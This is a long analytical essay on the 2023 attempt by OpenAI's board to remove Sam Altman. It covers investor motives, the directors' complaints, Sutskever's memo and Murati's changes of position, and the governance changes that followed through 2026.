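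Microsoft preferred that Altman return to OpenAI but was willing to employ him and his team itself. That would have been disastrous for the venture firms, which owned part of OpenAI but none of Microsoft's new subsidiary. Mathews wrote that Microsoft's move would leave them "holding the bag". Microsoft's offer therefore gave the other investors a more urgent reason to get Altman back to OpenAI, in addition to putting pressure on the board.

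### The regulators' inquiries

On 8 December 2023, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation into whether Microsoft had gained de facto control of OpenAI, citing Microsoft's "potentially important role" in Altman's return. British merger law distinguishes de facto control, which is the ability to determine a company's policy, from material influence over that policy. Microsoft accepted that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019.

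In March 2025 the UK competition authority decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, although it had "a high level of material influence". The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the regulator had been "defanged", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. heise online's *Microsoft & OpenAI* reports that the European Commission also looked into the partnership, and argues that being able to decide who runs a partner is a clear sign of de facto control.

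That argument overstates Microsoft's role, since Microsoft needed the staff's help to reverse the firing. But the British decision does not settle how much power Microsoft had in November 2023, because it describes the partnership in March 2025 and relies particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft's computing power. During the crisis, Microsoft was still OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. *Musk v. Altman* did not settle the question either. Musk accused Microsoft of helping to engineer a "coup", California Insider reports, but the jury found that his claims against Microsoft were also filed too late.

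The US Securities and Exchange Commission investigated whether Altman or OpenAI had misled investors. It sent OpenAI a subpoena in December 2023 and sought internal records from current and former directors, according to Reuters' *US SEC investigating if OpenAI investors were misled, WSJ reports*. Some people familiar with the inquiry called it a predictable response to the board's statement about Altman's candour. One said the agency had not identified any particular statement as misleading, according to a summary published by the American Bankruptcy Institute.

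The board's complaint might have concerned investors too, since a chief executive who is not candid with his directors may not be candid with the people who fund him. Yet the investors pressed for Altman's return before anyone had looked into the complaint.

### Opposition to the check, or protection of an asset

Some of the evidence suggests that investors disliked the board having power over Altman at all. Smith worried about a director who might use it, and people familiar with Microsoft's thinking said the company wanted changes to ensure that such an upheaval could never happen again. Nadella's public demand was milder. *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance* (Jones, 2023) reported that he objected to changes happening "without being in the loop", which is a demand for notice and influence, not for a chief executive whom nobody can dismiss.

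Most of what the investors did makes more sense as an attempt to protect their investment than as opposition to oversight of Altman. They had invested knowing that the nonprofit was in charge, and Microsoft had let its right to a director lapse. Microsoft then accepted a settlement that kept Altman off the board, put him under investigation and gave Summers a say over his future. It probably would not have accepted those terms if its main aim had been to free Altman from oversight.

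An invented example shows when the two motives would lead to different behaviour. Suppose an investor's stake is worth 100 if the chief executive stays and is honest, 60 if he stays and is misleading everyone, and 10 if he goes and the staff follow him. This investor wants him back even if it is certain that he is dishonest, because 60 is more than 10. If the staff would instead stay under a successor, leaving the stake worth 90, the investor should support the removal as soon as the chance of dishonesty is above 25%. Someone who opposed all checks would fight the removal in both cases.

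By Monday 20 November, OpenAI's investors were close to the first case, in which both kinds of investor want the chief executive back. We would have learned more from their conduct if the staff had been as indifferent as Sutskever expected. Microsoft would then have had little reason to plan for a $25 billion rescue, and investors might have listened to what the board had to say about Altman's honesty.

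That would not help a board in every dispute. Dishonesty can cost investors money, so a board that finds it might win their support. But OpenAI's nonprofit was also meant to restrain the company when the mission conflicted with investors' returns. A board that removed a successful chief executive for putting profit ahead of safety would be asking investors to accept a loss, and they would have reason to resist even if they did not object to oversight in principle.

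## Whether a better-prepared board could have made the removal last

By the Monday after the board fired Altman, a mass walkout by employees looked so likely that investors had little reason to weigh the board's complaint about him. The two main views of the crisis disagree about whether a better-prepared board could have prevented the walkout threat. If it could not have, directors at other companies have reason to be afraid of trying to remove a CEO.

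No one can test whether better preparation would have made the removal last, but the testimony and text messages that became public in 2026 show what the directors knew, whom they told and what else they could have done.

### The directors' reasons for acting

Helen Toner said in December 2023 that the directors had wanted "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", Fortune reported. Their specific complaints became public much later. *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* (Heath, 2026) contains extracts from Tasha McCauley's deposition, in which she agreed that six incidents had contributed to the decision. Several involved the joint safety board, which OpenAI ran with Microsoft to review new models before release.

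| Complaint about Altman | Who could vouch for it in November 2023 |
|---|---|
| Dragged his feet over adding an AI safety expert to the board | The directors, who took part in the discussions |
| Said the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4 | Toner, who had learned that it approved only one |
| Did not tell the directors about a GPT-4 test in India that skipped the safety board's review | The directors, for his silence; Microsoft, for the test |
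| Did not tell the directors before OpenAI released ChatGPT | The directors |
| Claimed McCauley had said that Toner should obviously leave the board | McCauley |
| Claimed the legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo did not need the safety board's review | Mira Murati, who supplied the screenshots |

The details about the three enhancements and Microsoft's part in the India test come from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

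In her deposition, Toner added complaints that had little to do with safety. At a dinner, other guests asked Adam D'Angelo about conflicts of interest at the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million venture fund. He emailed the board, and the directors learned that Altman owned the fund, even though he sat on the board as a supposedly independent director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman said he did not benefit from the fund. The directors also worried that OpenAI was giving the fund's companies engineering help and that OpenAI's own investors might gain nothing from it.

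Another dispute began in April 2023, when Altman emailed the directors to say that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large, because his company Quora sold a product built on models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner objected that the board had agreed to exclude only people closely involved with companies training competing frontier models, which Quora was not doing. Greg Brockman then offered a different reason for removing D'Angelo. Toner concluded that Altman and Brockman were "searching for an excuse" because D'Angelo had begun to supervise the company more actively.

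Altman rejects this picture. He testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson" (Newsday, 2026). When The Verge (2026) asked why the board had lost trust in him, he said that would be "a better question for them". Neither answer deals with the GPT-4 approvals or the fund.

Shivon Zilis, a former director who had no part in the vote, supports one of the complaints. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her telling the court that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern that OpenAI released ChatGPT without telling the directors. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she was not a neutral witness in his lawsuit. But she had also texted Altman her support on the day the board fired him.

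### What Sutskever's memo rested on

The independent directors had already discussed Altman with Ilya Sutskever when one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked Sutskever if he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with the 52-page memo, whose first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against each other. He sent it as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman.

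Sutskever told the jury that he had spent about a year gathering evidence, according to Reuters. In his deposition, he had said only that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. Either way, he checked very little of what he heard.

| Claim in the memo | How it reached Sutskever | Whom he did not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour | Brad Lightcap told Murati, who told Sutskever | Lightcap |
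| The payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman | Murati | Brockman |
| Altman had lied to Murati about Jason Kwon's opinion on the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo | Murati's screenshots | Kwon |
| Altman had retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati | Diane Yoon, whom the memo named as present at their meetings |

When a lawyer asked why he had not spoken to the people he named, Sutskever said, "It didn't occur to me."

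Secrecy would have been a better reason not to question Lightcap and Kwon, senior executives who saw Altman constantly and might have told him within the hour. But not asking them left the board with a 52-page document that relied heavily on one person. If the board had published it on the Friday, reporters would have called Lightcap and Kwon that afternoon, and a denial from either could have discredited the whole document.

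Murati has since confirmed one of the claims under oath. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that a lawyer asked her whether Altman had told her the truth when he said OpenAI's legal team had cleared a model to skip the safety board, and she answered "no". Her testimony is first-hand, but it is not independent of the memo, because the memo's version also came from her.

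The memo's weakness undermines only part of the board's case, because the directors knew firsthand about the ChatGPT launch, the fund and the attempt to remove D'Angelo.

### Murati's changes of position

The four directors had good reason to think Murati was on their side when, on 16 November 2023, they signed a document that dismissed Altman and named her interim chief executive. Her complaints went back more than a year. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a document from September 2022, apparently shared with Altman, in which she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing "chaos and churn". Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

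According to Toner, Murati told the directors that she did not want the interim CEO job unless they could "legitimize" their decision. Toner thought Murati's own support would have made it legitimate, since the staff trusted her and her evidence had helped persuade the board. But Murati "seemed totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. She and the board were each waiting for the other to justify it to OpenAI.

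By Sunday Murati was working openly for Altman's return. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages in 14 hours. Some of them show that she had already rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. At around 2:30 on Monday morning, Altman asked whether things were moving in a good or a bad direction. "Directionally very bad," she replied. She told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" and were convinced he could not be chief executive. She hoped that Satya Nadella could "help undo this".

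Those messages complicate the common account that the board explained itself to nobody. Keach Hagey reported that the directors refused to tell Murati their reasons when they offered her the job on Thursday, and that at one meeting the executives gave them 30 minutes to explain themselves or resign, or the executive team would quit. By Sunday night the directors had evidently told Murati a good deal, but she had already made up her mind and did not change it.

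Later on Monday morning Murati asked Nadella for a public statement of support for the OpenAI team. She was worried about losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk.

In her 2026 testimony, Mira Murati criticized both Altman and the board. She said that Altman told "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" and at times deceived her, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Yet she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification. Robertson and colleagues quote her as saying that the board had not followed "a process that could be trusted". They also report her testimony that after Altman came back, he still put off controversial decisions and told people what they wanted to hear.

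Murati called her concerns "completely management related". That description is hard to reconcile with her evidence about the safety review, but it may explain how she could supply much of the case against Altman without wanting him removed. Someone who complains to the board about a difficult boss may want the boss to behave better. The directors seem to have taken her evidence as support for removing him.

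In June 2026, Murati said she had known throughout exactly what she needed to do to restore order and keep the team together, 凤凰网科技 reported. Toner remembers her waiting to see who would win. Murati's texts from Sunday night support her own account, but her conduct on Friday, when she accepted the interim CEO post and then did little to defend the board's decision, seems to fit Toner's account better.

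### What the board could have done differently

The directors had withheld their evidence to protect Murati, and because a pattern of behaviour is hard to explain. But of McCauley's six complaints, only the one about GPT-4 Turbo clearly depended on Murati's screenshots. The board could have issued a short statement about the GPT-4 approvals, the ChatGPT launch and the startup fund without exposing any source inside the company. Disclosing the India test would have been more awkward, because it would have embarrassed Microsoft when the board most needed its patience.

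The board issued a longer statement on Sunday, which blamed Altman's "lack of transparency" with the directors but still gave no example. Murati texted Nadella that she was not putting her name on a statement, apparently this one.

It is much less clear that publishing examples would have been enough. Employees who had made ChatGPT a worldwide success might not have minded that the directors learned of it from Twitter. A false statement about safety approvals was more serious, and investors had their own reason to object to the fund. Good examples would probably have made some staff hesitate on Saturday, before the letter and Microsoft's job offer, but by Monday it was probably too late.

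Securing Murati's support in advance was feasible and mattered more. The directors feared that confiding in OpenAI's executives would alert Altman, but Murati had already been helping them without his knowledge, so asking whether she would defend the decision to the staff would have added little risk. If she had said no, the directors would have learned on Thursday that they had no interim chief executive, and could have waited. Instead they appointed her without first getting her agreement to defend the decision.

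The other executives were harder to prepare in advance. Brockman and Jakub Pachocki both resigned over the firing, so telling them beforehand would have been reckless. The board could still have met the executives on Friday afternoon, before they had to explain the firing to their own teams, with examples to support its decision and a plan for the company.

The board faced the same timing problem with Microsoft. Giving Nadella only a few minutes' notice is defensible, because he worked closely with Altman and might have warned him. But Nadella needed the name of a leader whom the staff would follow, and without Murati's commitment the board could not have given him one even if it had called earlier.

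The directors thought they had a successor in Murati, but when she turned against them, they had about two days to find someone else. They chose Emmett Shear, whom Murati described to Altman as "rando twitch guy". They could have secretly approached an outside candidate earlier, since that would have meant trusting only one more person. But without an insider's help, an outsider would have struggled to keep the researchers from leaving.

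Suspending Altman might have served the board better than dismissing him. The directors could have put him on leave and hired outside lawyers to interview Lightcap, Kwon and Yoon, which would have met the demand for a fair process and strengthened the weakest part of Sutskever's memo. The risk is that a suspended chief executive who expects to return has every reason to rally his supporters, though Altman did that even after he was dismissed.

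Less drastic steps than removing Altman had already stalled. The board had considered several AI safety researchers as new directors, including Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks, while Altman generally proposed people with commercial start-up backgrounds. Toner testified that Altman had contributed significantly to the deadlock. Platformer's view that the board could not have won by communicating better is plausible, but it would be less convincing if the board had secured Murati's support first.

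### The talks with Anthropic

The merger with Anthropic that the directors discussed that weekend would have given OpenAI new leaders immediately. Sutskever testified that Toner told the other directors about the idea on a board call. The Anthropic participants on a later call included Dario and Daniela Amodei, siblings who had left OpenAI and helped found Anthropic, and he recalled their excitement about the idea. He did not know which company had approached the other first, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive director.

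The Anthropic proposal was a poor way to make the removal last. OpenAI's staff had either chosen not to follow the Amodeis to Anthropic or joined OpenAI after the Amodeis left, and Microsoft could have vetoed the deal. The proposal also exposed the board to a damaging accusation from Altman's allies, that it had fired him to hand the company to a competitor. OpenAI's lawyer pursued that line in Sutskever's deposition, asking about the links between Anthropic's founders and Open Philanthropy, a funder with which Toner had worked. The timing counts against the accusation, because Sutskever placed the proposal on the Saturday or Sunday after the firing, and nothing in his account suggests that the directors had planned it beforehand. It looks more like something they improvised after losing their chosen replacement for Altman.

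The talks also exposed divisions among the four directors. In October 2023 Toner had published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He thought this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and at one point supported removing her from the board. Within weeks he was relying on her vote against Altman. Reuters reported that he then spent most of the weekend avoiding the internet and did not at first know about Microsoft's plan to hire Altman and his colleagues. A prepared board would have agreed beforehand how Sutskever, its best-known scientist, would answer the staff's questions.

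### How many people to tell

The directors' main dilemma was that they needed allies, but anyone they consulted might warn Altman, whom they expected to block them. An invented example shows the tradeoff. Suppose the removal fails if Altman hears about it early, and each person the directors tell has a 5% chance of letting it slip. If they tell three people, the chance that it stays secret is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Suppose also that a removal that stays secret has a 15% chance of lasting if the directors have told nobody, and a 50% chance if they have won over three influential people. Telling three people then gives an overall chance of 0.86 × 50%, or 43%, compared with 15% for telling nobody.

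| People told in advance | Chance of lasting if it stays secret | Overall chance, 5% leak risk each | Overall chance, 20% leak risk each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 50% | 43% | 26% |
| 10 | 60% | 36% | 6% |
| 20 | 65% | 23% | Under 1% |

Telling a few well-chosen people is better than telling nobody or telling many. With these figures, telling three people is worth the risk if each has less than about a one-in-three chance of leaking.

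The result depends on how much the first few allies help. If three confidants raised the chance of lasting only from 15% to 25%, the directors should tell them only if each had less than about a 16% chance of leaking. At OpenAI the larger figure is at least believable, because so much depended on Murati. The calculation also explains why Sutskever could reasonably have avoided interviewing everyone named in his memo, but the board had no similar excuse for failing to settle terms with someone who already knew most of what the memo said.

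### What happened when the reasons became public

Most of the board's reasons have since become public, which offers an imperfect test of whether publishing them would have helped. Toner described several in May 2024, Hagey's account followed in March 2025, and the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence early in 2026. In April 2026, The New Yorker published an investigation of Altman's trustworthiness by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Daring Fireball's *Let Us Learn to Show Our Friendship for a Man* (2026) said it ran to more than 16,000 words and called it "meticulously researched". In May, a jury heard testimony from Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley.

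No staff revolt against Altman followed, and investors kept paying more for OpenAI. It raised $40 billion at a $300 billion valuation in 2025, and its valuation had reached $852 billion by the trial. RTÉ's *OpenAI chief Altman to take stand in Elon Musk trial* (2026) mentioned a possible share offering at $1 trillion. People could now read the reasons for his removal and apparently did not think they disqualified him.

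Some safety staff did leave, but their departures are weak evidence of the disclosures' effect. Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 and complained that management would not give his team the resources it had promised, according to Fortune (2024). He left before Toner gave her interview, and his complaint was about what OpenAI had done since the crisis.

The test is weak mainly because doing nothing from 2024 onwards helped to keep Altman in his job, whereas on 17 November 2023, when he was already out, an employee who stayed at work and signed nothing would have helped to keep him out. Someone who would have accepted a successor if the board had given good reasons that Friday might also see no point in starting a campaign against Altman two years later, with no vacancy and no colleagues organising. That person's silence in 2026 therefore does not show that they would have joined a revolt in 2023.

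The workforce has also changed since the crisis. OpenAI had 770 employees then and has hired heavily since, and some of its best-known doubters have left. Newer staff could read the accusations before accepting a job, so people who found them intolerable could work elsewhere. Investors who distrust Altman can likewise choose not to invest.

Those who stayed have far more to lose. The company's valuation is about ten times the $86 billion planned for the 2023 tender offer, though individual stakes may have grown less because new shares have been issued. Even Altman's accusers have gained from OpenAI's success. Lightcap's text messages to Nadella during the crisis implied that Sutskever held about $4 billion in vested equity, the difference between the $25 billion and $29 billion estimates of what hiring OpenAI's staff would cost Microsoft. Sutskever told the jury in May 2026 that his stake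 was worth about $7 billion.

The reasons for the firing were easier to dismiss because they came out in pieces over two years, after the WilmerHale inquiry had allowed Altman to stay, and many came through a lawsuit by a competitor. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes Musk's lawyers using the former insiders' testimony to attack Altman's credibility, which gave employees a reason to see the testimony as serving Musk's case. WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI*, a programme on the New Yorker investigation, still introduced the firing as "mired in secrecy and confusion".

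A smaller group provides a better test, because its members knew the reasons for the removal while they could still act on them. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and, by Sunday night at the latest, Murati all knew the main complaints about Altman. Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who did not work at OpenAI, held out until Tuesday. Sutskever and Murati, who did, had backed Altman's return by Monday, and both said they feared the company would otherwise collapse. Five people are too few to prove much, but whether they worked at OpenAI predicted their side better than what they knew about Altman did.

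## What followed for Altman, his critics and OpenAI's oversight

Within a week of his dismissal, Altman had his job back and three of the four directors who had voted against him had lost their seats. Three years later, it is less clear who won and who lost.

### The WilmerHale inquiry

The inquiry was one of the few concessions the old directors won in the settlement, but they did not run it. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board when Altman returned, interviewed "several leading law firms" before choosing WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. OpenAI announced when the work ended in March 2024 that the firm had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and OpenAI executives.

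WilmerHale found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down. It concluded that the board's 17 November announcement "accurately recounted" the decision and the reasons for it. It also concluded that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The firm found that they had hurried, without making a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer their concerns.

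WilmerHale confirmed that the directors fired Altman for the reason they announced, a lack of candour, but OpenAI's summary does not reveal whether the firm thought the accusation was true. Given how many documents they had, the lawyers could probably have established whether Altman misstated how many GPT-4 enhancements the joint safety board had approved, but the summary does not mention this.

WilmerHale also found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". This seems to conflict with Tasha McCauley's later testimony, since four of the six incidents she confirmed involved safety reviews or safety expertise. Both accounts can be true only if the directors objected to what Altman told them about safety rather than to the products themselves.

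Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the inquiry produced no written report, according to Tech Brew's summary of The New Yorker's investigation of Altman. The firm briefed a special committee of the board, and OpenAI published six paragraphs. In 2023 the staff had complained that the directors never gave them written evidence, but they organised no comparable protest when the new board also withheld the details. People who cared mainly about fair procedure had a reason to ask for the full findings, although by March 2024 most employees already had the outcome they wanted.

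The committee recommended that the board endorse the decision to rehire Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again. OpenAI tightened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. It also added three directors: Sue Desmond-Hellmann; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, then chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Simo, who had been chosen to help oversee Altman, later took a senior management job under him.

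### What became of the people involved

| | Part in the removal | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Helen Toner | Voted for it and held out until Tuesday | Lost her seat; stayed at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology |
| Tasha McCauley | Voted for it and held out until Tuesday | Lost her seat |
| Adam D'Angelo | Voted for it and held out until Tuesday | Kept his seat; still a director in 2026 |
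| Ilya Sutskever | Wrote the memo, voted for removal, then changed sides | Left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Mira Murati | Supplied evidence, then worked for Altman's return | Left in September 2024 and founded Thinking Machines Lab |
| Greg Brockman | Lost the chair and resigned | Returned as president; running daily operations by August 2026 |
| Sam Altman | Lost his job | Still chief executive; a director again since March 2024 |

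Investors put about $5 billion into the AI companies that Sutskever and Murati later founded, even though the two had supplied most of the written case against Altman. Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised $1 billion in September 2024 and another $2 billion in April 2025, and Murati's Thinking Machines Lab raised $2 billion in July 2025. Sequoia, which had reportedly been ready in November 2023 to support whatever Altman chose to do, invested in Sutskever's company ten months later.

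Reuters reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had asked investors in its latest funding round not to back five rivals, including Sutskever's company. Revenge is an unlikely motive, because the list also included the search companies Perplexity and Glean, which had played no part in Altman's removal.

But these two careers are weak reassurance for directors elsewhere. Sutskever is one of the best-known scientists in the field, Murati had run the teams that built ChatGPT, and both had come to support Altman's return before the crisis ended. Toner and McCauley held out and had no comparable skills to offer venture capitalists, although neither depended on OpenAI for a living. D'Angelo held out with them and is still on the board, so voting against Altman did not by itself end a director's time there.

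Sutskever also kept his OpenAI equity. He disclosed in court that his stake was worth about $7 billion, which makes him one of the company's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Brockman testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Brockman stayed at the company and Sutskever left, so the gap between their stakes does not show that OpenAI penalised Sutskever.

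The size of Sutskever's stake is still puzzling. Brad Lightcap's messages in 2023 implied that he held about $4 billion when OpenAI was worth $86 billion, or nearly 5% of the company. The $7 billion stake he has since disclosed is less than 1% at a valuation of $852 billion. New share issues would explain part of the fall, he may have sold some of his holding, and the 2023 figure may have been wrong. The Next Web's *Ilya Sutskever discloses $7bn OpenAI stake during Musk-OpenAI litigation* notes that court filings have not disclosed the stake's legal form or vesting schedule.

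Altman's position is stronger than it was before his removal, at least formally. Parekh (2026), in the industry newsletter *AI*, describes a year in which Simo, Lightcap and another senior executive left and Brockman took over more of the company, while Altman remained chief executive. Altman has no equity in OpenAI, but the *OpenAI Report Card*, published by campaigners, puts his personal holdings in companies that do business with it at more than $2 billion.

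The old directors had worried about something similar when they learned that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. OpenAI ended his ownership in the spring of 2024, as Axios reported at the time. Public officials, whom Altman's employees cannot threaten with a walkout, have since taken up the broader complaint. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a US House committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to examine Altman's outside interests before OpenAI sells shares to the public. The campaigners also list D'Angelo, as a shareholder in Cerebras, a chip company with a $20 billion OpenAI contract.

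### Safety researchers and the cost of criticism

OpenAI's long-term safety team lost both its leaders when Sutskever and Jan Leike left in May 2024. Leike, who soon joined Anthropic, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI broke up the team, and within weeks Altman was leading a new safety committee with Taylor, D'Angelo and Seligman (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) reported this sequence with some scepticism. The committee's job was to make recommendations about safety decisions at the company he ran. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

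More departures followed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in April 2024, told Fortune that summer that about half of the roughly 30 people working on the long-term safety of AGI had gone. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, OpenAI has dissolved four safety-focused teams in about two years. In *OpenAI loses safety chief as leadership turnover continues ahead of IPO*, Chang (2026) reported that another of the company's top safety and policy executives would leave in July 2026.

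These departures have left fewer staff who might have supported a future board on safety grounds, as one would expect from Hirschman's argument about exit. They were not punishment for the removal, since most of those who left had nothing to do with it and many probably signed the letter.

In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had also required departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. The agreement barred them from mentioning that it existed. Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he was embarrassed by the clause and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former employees from the promise.

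In Hirschman's terms, the agreements let people exit only if they gave up their voice. They also make it risky to infer anything from the silence of people who left before May 2024, because some of them could have lost millions of dollars by speaking out.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he believed he would lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. He kept it because OpenAI later changed its policy, but he could not have known that would happen when he decided. No one who signed the November 2023 letter faced such a clear personal loss, because the threat to leave worked before anyone had to carry it out.

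Kokotajlo helped organise a June 2024 open letter asking for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. It called on AI companies to give up agreements like OpenAI's, to let staff report risks anonymously to directors and regulators, and to protect people who went public after other channels had failed. Thirteen people signed it, eleven of them current or former OpenAI employees. The four who still worked there signed anonymously.

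In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to file a brief supporting Musk's case against OpenAI. They argued that ending the nonprofit's control of the company would betray the mission, and that OpenAI's leaders had cited that control when recruiting people like them. This is the closest thing to a staff campaign for the kind of check the 2023 board had exercised, although all twelve had already left the company.

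747 people signed their names to a demand for Altman's return, while few current employees publicly asked for stronger oversight, and most of those did so anonymously. Perhaps hardly anyone inside cared about oversight. The exit agreements and anonymous signatures suggest that fear played some part, but staff have still confronted their leaders on some issues, as in the later dispute in which Brockman backed down. Most likely, many employees will push management over a particular decision they dislike, but far fewer will campaign about who sits on a board.

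### Money that depended on restructuring

Investors used their leverage more openly after the crisis than during it. When they put $6.6 billion into OpenAI in October 2024, at a valuation of $157 billion, the terms allowed the money to become debt if the company did not restructure within two years. The next round, in March 2025, was for up to $40 billion. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group that led it, planned to provide $30 billion but disclosed that it could cut this to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

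OpenAI's first restructuring plan, published in December 2024, would have left the charity with no more control than any minority shareholder. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025, and the charity kept formal control of the business.

Investors' response to the change is more revealing than the original terms. SoftBank did not withdraw when it learned that the charity would remain in charge, and it completed its investment after the October 2025 restructuring. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains that investors did get the cap on their returns removed. They insisted on uncapped returns but tolerated the charity's control, which is roughly what one would expect from people protecting an asset. That control was easier to accept because they had already seen the charity's board fire Altman in 2023 and then reinstate him within days.

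In exchange the charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that value for the end of 2025, along with about $41 million in grants made that year. The holdings include a warrant that gives the Foundation more shares if OpenAI's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a coalition of critics, raises the concern that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would serve the public better. Toner could argue in 2023 that even the company's destruction might fit the mission, but her successors would have to make that argument while the charity held this stake in the company.

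OpenAI may go public in 2027, which would add shareholders with an interest in the share price. *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second* (Dina, 2026) reports that Altman told Vanity Fair that if the share price drops, "then it falls". He risks little by saying this before the shares are trading.

### Who could remove Altman now

Before October 2025, the charity's directors could dismiss the chief executive themselves. The business is now a public benefit corporation whose own board oversees the chief executive. The charity, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints that board, so its control over the chief executive is less direct than before.

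The Foundation and the company have almost the same directors. At the closing, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation had eight directors: Altman and seven people whom OpenAI classed as independent. All except Kolter also joined the company's board. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reported that the Foundation added two bankers, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, to both boards in July 2026. In September it appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation board alone. That makes eleven Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board.

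On paper Altman is easier to outvote than he was in 2023, when insiders held half the board seats. He is now the only OpenAI executive among the eleven directors. If both boards decide by simple majority and the nine shared directors make up the whole company board, five of them could dismiss him. If only four wanted to, they could join Kolter and Christiano to form a majority of six on the Foundation board, then replace the company directors who disagreed. Kolter and Christiano could not remove him without at least four of the shared directors.

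This arithmetic leaves out the staff's threat to quit, which brought down the old board. The restructuring does not make researchers less able to leave, and the staff now have more equity to protect.

Other shareholders can now also remove company directors, a legal power they lacked in 2023. Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that this takes a two-thirds vote and is limited to a third of the board, or three of nine directors, in any twelve months. At the closing, Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors 47%. If votes followed those stakes, Microsoft and most of the others would have had to act together to reach two thirds without the Foundation. The Foundation can refill the seats, but a director who expects to be removed may be more careful about upsetting investors.

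The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the restructuring, subject to conditions. Both secured the Foundation's sole right to appoint the company's directors and its power to remove them. On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

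The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) adds some means of enforcement. OpenAI must give the state 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to a change of control or gives up its right to appoint directors. Senior managers must be available to meet state officials every quarter. A majority of the company's directors must be independent, but the company's board decides who counts as independent. Directors who serve on both the Foundation's and the company's boards must receive training each year on their separate duties from outside lawyers and the company's compliance chief.

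Neither attorney general set out when or how a board should dismiss a chief executive. The conditions are much more specific about unsafe models than about a chief executive misleading directors, which was the old board's complaint about Altman.

Critics doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Weissman, an advocate, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. November 2023 is arguably the exception, since the nonprofit's directors tried to assert control over the chief executive. But their failure supports the critics' doubts, and directors who earn their place by getting on with Altman are less likely to try again. Transformer describes the Foundation's directors at the time of the restructuring as people who "largely defer to Altman".

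Christiano's appointment is harder to dismiss. The old board had considered him as a director in 2023, while Altman favoured people from business. He also sits on the safety committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that he did not think the AI industry, "including OpenAI", was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. Someone with those views would be an unlikely choice for a board meant only to protect the chief executive.

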